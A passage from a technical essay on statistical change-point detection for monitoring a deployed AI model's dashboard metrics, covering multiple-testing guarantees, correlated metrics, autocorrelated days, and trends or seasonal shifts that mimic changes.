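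In the running example, a CUSUM statistic of 3.8 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.006, so three typical results would just pass. But if one of the three fell short, the operator would usually have to name none. By the same approximation, e-BH would name all three in about 15% of records and no metrics in about three quarters. A family-wise rule at 10% would name all three in 7% of records but at least one in 80%. The family-wise rule seems better here for someone looking for a clue.

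The choice of s matters in larger problems too. Peng and colleagues simulated 200 series, 15 of which changed. With s = 0.004, e-BH found all 15, with a false discovery rate of 4% to 5%. With s = 0.008, e-BH could report changes only if at least 16 series qualified, so at least one unchanged series had to qualify, and it found 66% of the changes on average. Benjamini–Yekutieli found all 15, with a false discovery rate of about 2%.

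### Lists without a guarantee

Several of the joint tests also produce a list of metrics that may have changed. For example, a large weight in Wang and Samworth's weighted average suggests a change, but a non-zero weight alone is weak evidence of one. With their recommended λ of 1.6 for a record of this size, most unchanged metrics would have a value above λ at some split, and so would usually receive at least a small weight.

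Gong and colleagues use higher criticism to decide how many streams to name. They find the n with the highest score and name the streams with the n smallest p-values. Suppose three of 40 metrics change so much that their p-values are almost zero. The score is 1.80 at n = 3, and it is higher at n = 4 whenever the smallest p-value among the 37 unchanged metrics is below about 0.015. With independent metrics, this happens in about 42% of records, so the list would often include a metric that had not changed, even when the real changes were large.

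Ranking the metrics by evidence of change avoids having to choose a cutoff between changed and unchanged ones. Peng and colleagues tested a ranking in the style of WAVE, a method that scores each series by combining estimated weights with the size of the change. In the simulations with 20 series, a randomly chosen changed series ranked above a randomly chosen unchanged one at least 99% of the time. A ranking may be enough for an engineer to decide what to examine first, but it is not enough to support a statement in an incident report that refusals changed and latency did not.

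For live detection, *Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2021) gives a method for listing the series that changed. When the alarm sounds, the method chooses one series as an "anchor", which determines how far to look back. For each other series, it adds up the values over that period, divides by the square root of the number of days, and lists the series if the result is far enough from zero. With a probability of at least, say, 95%, the list contains no unchanged series. This guarantee holds for any correlation between series, but it assumes independent days and a known baseline, and it does not cover the anchor.

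Finding all the strongly changed series takes longer, because a good detector raises the alarm before much evidence has built up. Chen and colleagues collected more data after the alarm in simulations with 100 series, and the list then included every strongly changed series in 95.6% to 100% of runs. They collected between 89 and 3,521 extra observations per series, depending on the size of the change and how many series it affected. The same formula gives about 144 more days for the running example. Fewer might be enough, but an operator who wants a complete list should expect to wait well beyond the alarm.

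Some changes are too small for any method to identify. Chen and colleagues consider detectors that usually raise the alarm within r observations of a change. Suppose m series (m ≥ 15) each change by at most 1/(8√r) standard deviations, or not at all. Then any list of changed series made at the time of the alarm contains at least m/32 errors on average in the worst case. For an alarm within 16 days, the limit is 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points in the running pass rate.

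A live detector also cannot keep the family-wise error rate below 100% in every situation. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a detector with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one even if nothing ever changes. If the operator waits for that alarm and then reads the list of changed metrics, every metric on it is a false positive. They propose limiting the error rate per unit of expected monitoring time instead. With a limit of 0.001 per day, the false discovery rate is at most 5% for any rule that stops monitoring after 50 days on average.

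### False metrics and false dates

Some methods with similar-sounding guarantees control errors over dates instead of metrics. *TUNE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests the dates found by any detection algorithm, including wild binary segmentation. For each date, it compares the data from a fixed number of days before and after. It sets the threshold so that, in a record without changes, the highest value of this comparison across all possible dates would exceed it only 5% of the time. Because the threshold accounts for every possible date, it remains valid whichever dates the algorithm chose. ARM's maximum over splits relies on the same idea.

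In TUNE, a family-wise error means confirming a date with no real change nearby. When there are many metrics, TUNE combines them into one comparison, so a confirmed date does not show which metrics moved.

Davis and Walther (2026), in *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection*, similarly apply false discovery control to time. Their method reports stretches of a single series that should each contain a change. With the rate set at 10%, on average at most 10% of the reported stretches contain no change. This could help an operator whose pass rate has changed many times in a year, but it does not help identify which of 40 metrics moved.

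An operator who wants to know both when the model's behaviour changed and which metrics moved must allow for errors in both answers. If an operator confirmed all six dates in the Claude Code episode and then tested the metrics at each date with a family-wise error rate of 5%, the chance of wrongly naming at least one metric could be as high as 30%. Keeping that overall chance at 5% would mean using an error rate below 1% at each date.

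### Detected but not named

In the running example, the sum of squares detects the change in about 74% of records. To name all three metrics that moved, each metric's own statistic must exceed the threshold of 4.2. Each statistic has an expected value of 3.8, so all three exceed the threshold in only about 4% of records. The operator will therefore often know that something changed without knowing which metrics moved. Dandapanthula and Ramdas report the same gap in live monitoring, where identifying the streams that changed can take more evidence than raising a general alarm.

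The next table shows how much of the gap various measures would close. Like the earlier calculations, it assumes independent noise and counts only the split at the true date.

| What the operator does | Chance of naming each changed metric | Chance of naming all three |
|---|---|---|
| Searches all dates with 40 metrics | 35% | 4% |
| Monitors only 10 metrics, including these three | 48% | 11% |
| Waits another 180 days | 62% | 24% |
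| Tests one date chosen in advance | 70% | 35% |
| Collects 2.2 times as much data each day | 93% | 80% |

Collecting more data each day helps most. For the pass rate, this means running 110 tasks a day instead of 50, and the noise in the other two metrics would have to fall by the same proportion. Waiting longer helps less, because the record still has only 90 days from before the change. Monitoring fewer metrics helps only a little, and the operator must choose them before seeing the data.

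The operator can easily choose the date in advance if the release log shows that a new version went out on day 90. The threshold then needs to be only 3.3, because there are 40 tests instead of 7,200. If the log lists six releases and the operator tests all of them, the threshold rises to about 3.8 and the chance of identifying each metric that moved falls to about 52%.

An operator can also test predefined groups of metrics, such as five measures of answer quality or five of speed. If there were eight groups of five and all three changed metrics were in the same group, adding the squared CUSUM values within each group would identify that group in about 97% of records. If the three were in different groups, each of those groups would have only about a one in four chance of being identified. Grouping therefore helps when metrics that tend to change together in a failure are in the same group,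 but the operator learns only that at least one metric in the group changed.

Ouerfelli and colleagues developed their tests for such groups. The detected date may be wrong, so their grid-based test repeats the comparison with many possible boundaries around it and flags a group only if the result is significant for every combination of boundaries. One of these combinations depends only on the true dates, not the data, so noise cannot have selected it. In the simulations with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, this test flagged the changed block in 90% of records and wrongly flagged the unchanged one in 3%. With a shift of 0.15, it flagged the changed block in only 14%. The width of the margin for error in the date is a weak point. Its theoretical formula contains a constant of 148, which Ouerfelli and colleagues replaced with 0.15 in most of their simulations, so in practice the guarantee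 depends on tuning.

They also tried using odd-numbered days to find the date and even-numbered days to test the blocks, so that the test days had no influence on the date. With one change in the record, the error rate stayed at 5% for every shift size, but the test found the changed block in only 74% of records when the shift was 0.3. In the running example, splitting the data would leave 45 test days on each side of the change. The chance of identifying each changed metric would then be 28% at best, which is lower than when searching all the dates with the full record.

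Collecting fresh data after the alarm avoids this loss. Both sides of the comparison need new data, because the old days before the detected date helped to choose that date. If the operator can still run the previous version, it can run both versions side by side on new tasks. Running 4,500 tasks with each version would match the amount of data from the 90 days before and after the change, and could take hours instead of months. With 40 metrics to test, this would give a 70% chance of identifying the pass rate as one that moved, and about 7,000 tasks with each version would raise the chance to 93%. Anthropic's investigators did something similar with the lines of the Claude Code prompt. Telemetry is harder to repeat, because the operator would have to send a random share of real users to the old version.

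As in a scan of a single metric, the estimated size of a change tends to be too large. In the running example, when the pass rate is flagged as having moved, its estimated drop averages about 5.1 points, though the true drop is 4. Fresh data would give a less biased estimate.

### Metrics missing from the list

These guarantees all limit false entries in the list of changed metrics, but none shows that the metrics left off the list stayed the same. In the running example, each of the three metrics that changed is left off the list in about 65% of records.

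A series that a method does not identify may still have changed, as Chen and colleagues' analysis of weekly deaths in the United States shows. Their method raised an alarm in the week ending 28 March 2020, at the start of the first wave of Covid-19, and identified increases in New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Michigan and Louisiana. People were also dying of Covid-19 in other states, including Washington, but there was not yet enough evidence of an increase there for the method to identify them.

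The list of metrics that moved can also be empty after a real change. Ouerfelli and colleagues suggest that each metric's change may be too weak to identify, or that the metrics may have changed only in how they relate to one another. Testing each metric separately cannot detect the second kind of change. For instance, a model might start to fail mainly on the questions it answers at length, while its overall pass rate and average length stay the same.

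To argue that a metric did not move, the operator should report a confidence interval for the size of its change. With 4,500 fresh tasks for each version, the 95% interval for the difference in pass rate is about ±2 points, so an observed drop of 1 point would be compatible with anything from a 3-point drop to a 1-point rise. Intervals that hold for all 40 metrics at once are wider, at about ±3.4 points. Narrowing the interval for the pass rate alone to ±1 point would take about 19,000 tasks for each version.

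## What do correlations between metrics and between days do to the results?

The detection rates calculated so far assume that each metric's noise is independent of the other metrics' noise and of its own noise on earlier days. Correlation between metrics can make a change easier or harder to detect, depending on which metrics moved. Positive correlation between days makes a real change harder to detect and, with ordinary thresholds, causes many false alarms.

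### Metrics that fluctuate together

Metrics measured on the same prompts tend to move together, because a day of hard questions lowers the pass rate and lengthens the answers. If one judge scores helpfulness, accuracy and tone, its inconsistencies affect all three scores. Operators also compute some metrics from others. If 25 of the 50 daily tasks are coding tasks, the overall pass rate and the coding pass rate have a correlation of about 0.7, because they share those 25 results.

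The squared signal measures how large a change is relative to the noise. For two metrics with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, which shift by a and b, it is

(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

| Shift in first metric | Shift in second metric | Squared signal, no correlation | Squared signal, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 10 |

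In the first row, only the first metric has shifted, so the second can be used to estimate the noise they share. Subtracting 0.8 times the second metric from the first keeps the whole shift but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6, and (1/0.6)² is 2.8. In the second row, both metrics move as they would on any unusual day, and the second adds little information to the first. In the third row, the metrics move apart, which noise rarely causes because they normally move together.

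If an unchanged metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the pass rate in the running example, using it would raise the pass rate's expected CUSUM statistic from 3.8 to 6.4. The squared signal would be 2.8 times as large, which is the same gain as from running 2.8 times as many tasks a day.

A test that ignores the correlation misses this gain, and its threshold may also be wrong. The threshold of 4.2 for the largest of 40 CUSUM values remains safe, because it is calculated by adding up each metric's chance of a false alarm, and the overall chance can't exceed that sum however the metrics are correlated. But correlation can make the threshold of 73 for the sum of squares too low. If every pair of the 40 metrics has a correlation of 0.5, noise pushes the sum above 73 at any given split about 11% of the time, instead of 0.1%. Over all 179 splits, more than half of the records with no change would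 cause a false alarm. Shuffling whole days gives a correct threshold, but it would be roughly 230, far above the expected sum of 84 in the running example.

### Why whitening can name the wrong metrics

Whitening removes the correlation by replacing the metrics with weighted combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal noise. The operator then runs an ordinary test on the combinations. This keeps all the information about whether and when something changed, but each combination mixes several metrics, so a change in one metric can appear in many combinations.

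The usual symmetric form of whitening turns a shift of 1 in the first of two metrics with a correlation of 0.8 into shifts of 1.49 in the first new series and −0.75 in the second. If the first metric were the pass rate and it fell by one standard deviation halfway through the 180 days, the second series would have an expected CUSUM statistic of 5.0. It would exceed the threshold of 4.2 about 79% of the time, even though the metric it seems to represent did not change.

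Another common form of whitening leaves the first metric alone and subtracts from the second the part that can be predicted from the first. The same change then becomes a shift of 1 in the first series and −1.33 in the second, so the second metric appears to have moved more even though it did not change.

How far whitening spreads a change depends on how the metrics are correlated. If all 40 metrics have pairwise correlations of 0.5, symmetric whitening turns a shift of 1 in one metric into a shift of 1.38 in its own series and only 0.03 in each of the others. The spread is greatest in small groups of closely related metrics, which are common on a dashboard. An operator can still use whitening to find the date of a change, as long as the test for which metrics moved uses the original metrics.

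### Choosing metrics while modelling the correlations

*Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* (Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2021) uses the correlations without replacing the metrics. Its main method, CAPA-CC, searches for periods when some metrics depart from a normal level and then return to it. The paper also gives a version for lasting changes, which can replace the CUSUM statistic in wild binary segmentation.

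For a given stretch of days and a given group of metrics, the method calculates how much better the data fit if only that group may have a different average. This improvement is called the saving. It depends on the precision matrix, the inverse of the table of covariances, which describes how each metric relates to another once the rest are known. The method then subtracts a penalty that depends on the number of metrics in the group, k. For p metrics and T days, the penalty is the smaller of

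2 log T + 2k log p

p + 2√(p log T) + 2 log T

The method declares a change if the best group's saving is larger than its penalty. For 40 metrics and 180 days, the penalty is 17.8 for one metric and 32.5 for three. For ten or more metrics, the second expression is smaller. Adding more metrics then does not increase the penalty, so the method reports that all 40 changed.

The running example shows how this can identify the right metric. Say that only the pass rate fell, by 0.57 standard deviations, and that one unchanged metric has a correlation of 0.8 with it. Leaving out the noise, the savings would be:

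| Group allowed to change | Saving | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 40.6 | 17.8 | 22.8 |
| The unchanged metric | 26.0 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| Both | 40.6 | 25.1 | 15.5 |

The second row has a positive score because a rise in the unchanged metric could explain part of the gap that opened between the two metrics. A fall in the pass rate explains the whole gap, and adding the unchanged metric improves nothing. Without the correlation, the saving for the pass rate would be 14.6, which is less than the penalty.

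Forty metrics can form about a trillion groups, too many to check one by one. Tveten and colleagues simplify the saving by using plain averages of the chosen metrics, and assume that each metric is directly related only to a few neighbours in a list. If those neighbours are at most r places away, the amount of computation for p metrics is proportional to p × 2^r. The simplified saving is never larger than the exact one, so it cannot add false alarms. With ten metrics, it noticeably reduced power only when the correlation setting was 0.99 and few metrics had changed.

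One simulation by Tveten and colleagues had 100 variables and 1,000 observations, with three anomalies that lasted 30, 20 and 10 observations and affected 1, 10 and 30 variables. They scored each method on how well it separated abnormal observations from normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They tuned all three methods in the table to a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Correlation between variables | Strength setting | Models correlations | Whitens first | Ignores correlations |
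|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly between neighbours | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Mainly between neighbours | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Equal for all pairs | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Equal for all pairs | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Ignoring strong correlations was clearly the worst choice. Whitening did best when every pair of variables was equally correlated, which fits the calculation above, because whitening then hardly spreads a change to other variables. The method that modelled correlations assumed that each variable had at most four neighbours on either side. It still found most of the signal when the variables were equally correlated, even though this assumption is badly wrong in that case.

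The exception is a change that moves many positively correlated metrics by the same amount, as in the second row of the first table. Tveten and colleagues often found that the test that ignored correlations had more power in this case. This matters for AI systems because a worse model might well lower several related quality scores together. Running both kinds of test, with thresholds raised to account for using two, seems safer than relying only on the one that models correlations.

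The list of changed variables is much less reliable than the detection. With 100 variables, five of them changed, and strong correlation between neighbours, the method that modelled correlations listed 38 variables on average. It found 63% of the changed variables, and on average half of each list was correct. Ignoring the correlations gave a shorter list of about 11, which was 79% correct but included only 42% of the changed variables. The long lists come partly from records in which the method flagged every variable as changed. Tveten and colleagues recommend recalculating the list with only the first of the two penalties, but the new list still has no guaranteed error rate.

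### A poorly estimated correlation matrix

Correcting for correlations between metrics is worthwhile when they are strong but can do harm when they are weak. To make the correction, an operator with 40 metrics must estimate 780 correlations. Tveten and colleagues found that assuming the wrong correlation structure did limited harm, but that estimating every correlation from a short record without assuming any structure could do more. They tested Wang and Samworth's weighted average on 200 observations of 100 variables, one of which changed. When neighbouring variables were weakly correlated, the typical error in the date of the change was 1.4 observations if the method ignored the correlations and 3.4 if it used the full estimated matrix. When every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.9, using the matrix reduced the error from 11.7 observations to 0.4.

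The inverse of an estimated covariance matrix is also biased. With 40 metrics and 90 days of normally distributed data, it overstates the squared signal in new data by about 85% on average, so a threshold that treats the matrix as known would be too low. Limiting the number of direct relationships between metrics reduces this problem.

A real change can make unrelated metrics look correlated. If two such metrics both fall by two standard deviations halfway through the record, their correlation over the whole record is about 0.5. A method that used this figure would treat part of the change as normal shared movement. The operator should estimate correlations from a period without known changes, or subtract the estimated changes first. Tveten and colleagues use medians and ranks to limit the influence of short anomalies, but this does not help much when half the record comes after the change.

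### The pump

Tveten and colleagues developed the method for an industrial pump whose sensors record temperatures, pressures and flow. They first used regression to remove the effect of operating conditions such as what was being pumped. This left five series, two of which had a correlation of 0.89. Engineers had marked four periods of poor operation.

Tveten and colleagues adjusted the penalty until the method reported four anomalies. Three fell within marked periods. The fourth did not match any, though it looked abnormal in the graph. The method also missed one short marked period that left almost no trace in the data. Without a separate category for isolated extreme values, the method reported four more false anomalies.

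This support is modest because the analysis used the known number of anomalies and covered only one pump. The size of the adjustment is more informative. The penalty had to be 11 times the default, equivalent to a CUSUM threshold about 3.3 times as high. Tveten and colleagues explain that the penalty had to compensate for everything the model left out, including trends, changing correlations and autocorrelation.

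### When one day resembles the next

Some AI metrics are more autocorrelated than others. A pass rate on fixed tasks that the model attempts afresh each day probably has little autocorrelation while nothing changes. Telemetry is likely to have more, because the same users return with the same projects and heavy server load can last for days.

A first-order autoregression is the simplest model of correlation between days. Each day's deviation from the normal level is φ times the previous day's deviation, plus new noise. With φ = 0.5, the correlation between two days is 0.5 if they are one day apart, 0.25 if they are two days apart, and so on. Good and bad days come in runs, so they cancel out more slowly in an average than independent days would.

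The variance that matters for a long average is the long-run variance:

daily variance × ( 1 + 2 × (correlation at 1 day + correlation at 2 days + …) )

For φ = 0.5, the correlations at all lags add up to 1, so the long-run variance is three times the daily variance. The noise that matters for CUSUM is therefore √3, or about 1.7, times the ordinary standard deviation. For this purpose, 180 days contain about as much information as 60 independent days.

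If the operator ignores the correlation between days, the false-alarm rate rises sharply. For the older, unweighted CUSUM test, a nominal rate of 5% becomes about 57% in long records. Estimating the noise from differences between successive days protects the estimate from a step, but it raises the false-alarm rate further, to 92%, because neighbouring days resemble each other and their small differences make the noise estimate too low.

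Correlation between days causes even more false alarms when a test adds up many metrics. With φ = 0.5, each unchanged metric contributes an average of 3 instead of 1 to the sum of squares, so the sum over 40 metrics averages 120. Almost every unchanged record would therefore exceed 73, the threshold for independent days.

Some dashboards show seven-day moving averages, which creates autocorrelation because neighbouring values share six of their seven days. A noise estimate based on the differences between neighbouring values is then only a seventh of the correct figure for CUSUM, so an operator should scan the raw daily values instead.

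Allowing for real autocorrelation removes the false alarms, but changes are still harder to detect because the data contain less information. In the running example, φ = 0.5 would reduce each changed metric's expected statistic from 3.8 to 2.2, and a single scan of the pass rate would detect the drop about 16% of the time instead of 73%. Running more tasks each day would reduce only the noise that comes from having few tasks, not the noise from conditions that persist from day to day.

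### Estimating the long-run variance

The usual estimate adds up the observed covariances between days up to some maximum distance apart. An unmodelled change distorts this estimate because the days before it lie on one side of the overall average and the days after it lie on the other. Days on the same side then appear correlated, even when the noise is independent.

If the operator adds up the covariances between days up to ten days apart with equal weight, the drop in the running example multiplies the estimated long-run variance by about 2.5. This reduces the expected statistic from 3.8 to 2.4, below the threshold of 3.2. A larger drop would also increase the noise estimate, so the expected statistic would never exceed about 3.1, however large the drop.

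To reduce this interference, the operator can subtract the estimated change before calculating the covariances, as Bücher and Decker do for each metric. The operator can also use weighted differences between values several days apart, with weights that add to zero. A constant level then cancels out, and a step affects only the differences that span it.

Block permutation avoids a direct estimate by shuffling blocks of consecutive days instead of single days, which preserves the runs within each block. With φ = 0.5, ten-day blocks keep about 87% of the long-run variance and five-day blocks about 74%, so the resulting threshold is slightly too low. Longer blocks keep more of the variance but leave fewer blocks to shuffle, and 180 days contain only 18 blocks of ten days. Any real change also remains in the shuffled data. In the running example, this would raise the threshold by about a third,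 so the operator should again subtract the estimated change before shuffling.

Prewhitening removes the predictable part of each value. With φ = 0.5, the operator subtracts half of the previous day's value from each day's value and scans the results. This halves the shift but reduces the standard deviation by only 13%, so the expected statistic correctly falls to 2.2. However, a shift can inflate the estimate of φ. A step of two standard deviations in the middle of an independent series produces an apparent φ of about 0.5, and prewhitening with that value would needlessly remove more than half of the expected statistic.

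Mild autocorrelation is easy to overlook. With 90 days of data, an estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.1, so if the true value is 0.2, the estimate will not differ significantly from zero roughly half the time. That much autocorrelation still raises the unweighted test's false-alarm rate from 5% to about 17%, so an operator should allow for it even if a check does not find it.

### Several changes in one autocorrelated series

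When there are several changes, finding them requires the long-run variance, but estimating the long-run variance requires knowing where the changes are. In *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (2020), Cho and Fryzlewicz avoid estimating the long-run variance separately. As in WBS2, they rank possible changes and look for large gaps in the list of CUSUM values, but they use each gap to suggest a different number of changes. They then fit the changes and an autoregression together, and use the Schwarz criterion to decide which changes to keep.

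In one of Cho and Fryzlewicz's simulated settings, their method found the correct number of changes in 87% of records and reported false changes in 0.1% of records without changes. DeCAFS, which also allows for autoregressive noise and for slow wandering of the level, found the correct number in 77% and had a false-alarm rate of 9.9%. A variant of Cho and Fryzlewicz's method without the search for gaps reported at least three extra changes in 75% of records. In a harder setting, the full method found the correct number in only 32% of records but raised no false alarms. In that setting, a competing method with a nominal error rate of 5% reported changes in 94% of the records without changes.

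It is unclear how close these results are to the best possible. Cho and Kirch wrote in 2021 that they knew of limits on detecting many changes only for independent noise with tails no heavier than a bell curve's.

### Wild binary segmentation for many dependent series

*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends wild binary segmentation to many autocorrelated series at once. It uses the sum of squares and the maximum, each with the weighted CUSUM statistic and the older, unweighted one.

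Each statistic is corrected for autocorrelation. The sum of squares has an estimate of the contribution from noise alone, including the covariances between nearby days, subtracted from it. For the maximum, each series is divided by an estimate of its own long-run standard deviation. This estimate uses weighted differences of four equally spaced values, with weights of about 0.19, 0.28, 0.38 and −0.86. With a spacing of ten days, each difference spans 30 days, so a single step in a 180-day record affects 30 of the 150 differences.

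The operator can run both tests and combine their p-values, p₁ and p₂, through

½ tan( π(½ − p₁) ) + ½ tan( π(½ − p₂) )

Wang and colleagues prove that when nothing has changed, the two tests become independent in large samples and this sum then follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives the combined p-value. For example, p-values of 0.01 and 0.40 combine to about 0.02. The combined test therefore loses little power when only one of the two tests detects a change.

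To check the false-alarm rates, Wang and colleagues simulated 250 or 500 series with 400 or 800 observations and no change. The nominal rate was 5%.

| Tests | Independent observations | Dependence over two time steps |
|---|---|---|
| The six new tests | 2.4% to 8.4% | 2.0% to 7.2% |
| Two older tests that allow for dependence | 3.2% to 7.2% | 3.2% to 7.2% |
| Two older tests that assume independence | 3.4% to 8.8% | 100% |

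The last figure shows how badly an ordinary joint test can fail, although a 40-metric dashboard is much smaller than these examples. The simulations favoured the new tests in one respect, because the simulated dependence ended after two time steps and the tests' correction to the sum of squares covered two or three. For 40 metrics and 180 days, the formula for the correction's length also gives two days. If φ is 0.5, this captures about 83% of the long-run variance, but it would capture far less of a disturbance that lasts a week.

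To find several changes, Wang and colleagues compute both the maximum and the sum-of-squares statistics on random intervals and apply the narrowest-over-threshold rule. After each cut, they exclude a zone on either side of the estimated date to avoid finding the same change twice. They tested this on 500 series of 400 observations each, with changes after observations 120 and 280. The maximum gave more accurate dates when only a few series changed, the sum of squares was more accurate when many did, and the combined method stayed fairly accurate throughout.

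That test excluded a zone of 60 observations on either side. With daily data, a zone that long would hide most of the Claude Code changes. A shorter zone is possible, but the theory assumes a fixed number of changes separated by a fixed share of the record's length.

The theory also assumes that the noise has a stable pattern, that dependence between days fades quickly, and that no common fluctuation affects a large share of the series. A judge that scores half the metrics could easily violate the last condition. Wang and colleagues leave such common fluctuations to future work.

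Wang and colleagues applied the six procedures to 119 monthly series about the US economy and found between five and seven changes, while the older tests that allow for dependence found one or none. When limited to a single change, the procedure using the sum of squares placed it in April 2022 and the one using the maximum placed it in June 2020. In daily electricity use by 289 customers, the new procedures found between four and six changes. Nobody knows the true dates in either case, and Wang and colleagues note that the estimated dates don't show which customers were responsible or whether a change was seasonal or lasting.

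### Which lists of metrics remain valid

Most of the error guarantees for identifying which metrics moved still hold when metrics are correlated with each other, but not when days are. ARM, the rank-based method of Peng and colleagues, has an exact error rate only if days are independent. Holm's method and the two false discovery procedures also need independent days, because their p-values come from shuffling days too. Peng and colleagues say that shuffling blocks of days instead of single days makes the guarantee approximately valid when days are correlated.

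Bücher and Decker's method seems the most likely to handle both kinds of dependence. It allows any correlation between metrics and adjusts its threshold accordingly. If many metrics nearly duplicate one another, the threshold falls because there are fewer separate chances of a false alarm. Dependence between days must fade with time, but it can fade more slowly than Wang and colleagues allow. The noise must also keep the same pattern throughout the record, and each metric may change only once. An operator whose record contains several changes would therefore apply the method separately to the stretch around each one.

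The guarantee is approximate, and 180 days may be too few for the approximation to be good. Bücher and Decker recommend blocks whose length grows with the cube root of the record length, separated by short gaps. For 180 days, this might mean blocks of about five days. One term in their upper bound on the excess error rate is then at least 0.7 times an unknown constant, so the operator cannot use the theorem to check whether the actual error rate is close to the nominal 5%. Simulating records with similar autocorrelation and no change would be a better check.

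Correlation between days makes changed metrics harder to identify, even with a valid threshold. With independent days and 40 uncorrelated metrics, Bücher and Decker's method would identify each changed metric in the running example about half the time. With φ = 0.5, this falls to about 5%, and the operator would need 540 days of data, with the change still in the middle, to get back to half.

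## What if the metrics move although the model has not changed?

The methods described so far assume that a metric stays level between changes. Many metrics from real use do not, because users' questions get longer over the months and weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic. A method that fits only flat stretches will approximate this movement with steps and report a change-point at each one.

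### A ramp and a weekly cycle

Suppose the average answer length rises in a straight line by three daily standard deviations (3σ) over the 180 days. The averages before and after any split differ by half the total rise, 1.5σ. The CUSUM weight is greatest in the middle, so the statistic peaks near day 90, at an expected 10σ. Binary segmentation splits the record there, although nothing happened on that day. Each half has an expected statistic of 3.6σ, above the threshold of 3.2σ, so the search will often add changes near days 45 and 135. It then usually stops, because the expected statistic for each quarter is only 1.3σ.

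Wild binary segmentation produces the same staircase, because the longest interval has the largest statistic on a steady ramp. More data makes the problem worse. With nine times as many answers a day, the noise would fall to a third and the same ramp would produce about seven false change-points.

A weekly cycle could lead wild binary segmentation to report dozens of changes in a 180-day record where ordinary binary segmentation would report none. Suppose weekend values are 3σ below weekday values, which is possible when each daily average covers thousands of conversations. If the record starts on a Monday, a scan of all 180 days has an expected statistic below 2σ at every split, because both sides contain nearly the same share of weekends. But an interval from Monday to Sunday has an expected statistic of 3.6σ for a split after Friday. Wild binary segmentation searches such short intervals,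 and the record contains 25 weekends with two edges each.

Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, analysed 362 years of temperatures in central England and warned that methods for detecting mean shifts can report a long warming trend as a series of steps. They preferred a model in which the trend changes in the late 1980s. Methods for detecting other kinds of change can fail in the same way. In simulations in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026), a procedure called MuBreD treated smooth evolution as structural breaks and greatly overestimated how many there were.

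### Where the movement comes from

A change in the mix of tasks alone can produce the drop in the running example. Suppose 60% of the tasks are coding tasks, and the model passes 70% of those and 40% of the others. Its overall pass rate is 58%. If the coding share falls to 47%, the pass rate falls to 54%, even though the model does as well as before on both kinds of task. Revising the test set can cause the same drop if the operator replaces ten of the 50 daily tasks with tasks whose pass rate is 20 percentage points lower.

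Users also adapt to the model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) compared two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. It ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on both models to measure the improvement from the model alone, then compared those prompts with newer ones on DALL-E 3 to measure the improvement from users rewriting their requests. The rewriting accounted for a substantial share of the total improvement. An upgrade could therefore appear in telemetry as a step followed by a ramp while users learn.

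In medicine, doctors' responses to a model's predictions can make a good model look bad. When a model predicts that a patient is likely to return to hospital, doctors may arrange extra care that prevents the return. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that a smaller share of the model's warnings then come true than would have without the extra care. If doctors act on more warnings as they come to trust the model, its measured accuracy can fall even though the model is no worse. Randomly assigning treatment avoids this bias, but hospitals cannot always do that.

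*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) offers an alternative that uses only untreated patients. It uses a CUSUM procedure to check whether patients with the same predicted risk still have the same outcomes. This is valid if the treatment decision depends only on the prediction and other recorded information, or if the bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment stays constant. An operator of an AI assistant faces a similar problem with corrections and retries, because users who trust the assistant less may check its answers more often.

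### Keeping the inputs the same

The simplest remedy is to send the same prompts every day, as GardenBench does. But these prompts miss faults such as the stale-session bug in Claude Code, and they gradually stop resembling what people ask.

When the operator revises the task set, running the old and new versions side by side shows how large a step the revision causes. This doubles the number of tasks run each day, and a month may be too short. With 50 tasks a day in each set and independent results, the operator could estimate the step only to within about 3.5 points after 30 days.

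For telemetry, the operator can reweight the results to a constant mix of tasks. In the example above, counting each coding result 1.29 times and each other result 0.75 times brings the pass rate back to 58%. This adds little noise if the mix has changed only slightly. But if coding fell to 10% of the tasks, five results a day would determine 60% of the score, and the daily noise would rise from 6.7 points to 12.6. Reweighting also corrects only for categories that the operator records, so it does not help if the coding tasks themselves get harder. Feng and colleagues (2022) also warn that a CUSUM with estimated weights may not keep its false-alarm rate, especially when some kinds of case are very unlikely to appear in the data.

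Another approach is to run a frozen reference model on the same inputs and subtract its score from the deployed model's score. Harder questions should lower both scores, so much of their effect cancels out. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for an international assessment of ozone, similarly recommends looking at nearby stations when a change at one station has no known cause.

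Subtracting the reference model's score adds that model's noise. If the two scores are equally noisy, the difference is less noisy than the deployed model's score only when their correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8 the noise falls by 37%, and at 0.3 it rises by 18%. The operator must pay to run two models and must control the reference model's weights, because a hosted model could also change. The two models must also react similarly to new inputs. If harder questions lower the deployed model's score by six points and the reference model's by two, a false drop of four points remains.

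### Modelling the movement

An analyst can also fit a trend and a seasonal pattern together with the steps. Lund and Shi (2020), in *Short Communication*, argue for this in a comment on WBS2. One of the WBS2 test signals alternates regularly between levels, and they would fit a periodic component to it instead of a long list of change-points. They also ran the software on pure noise with 100 observations. WBS reported at least one change in 20% of records and WBS2 in 16%, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary penalised fit. These false detections are another reason, besides seasonality, to be sceptical of a long list of dates.

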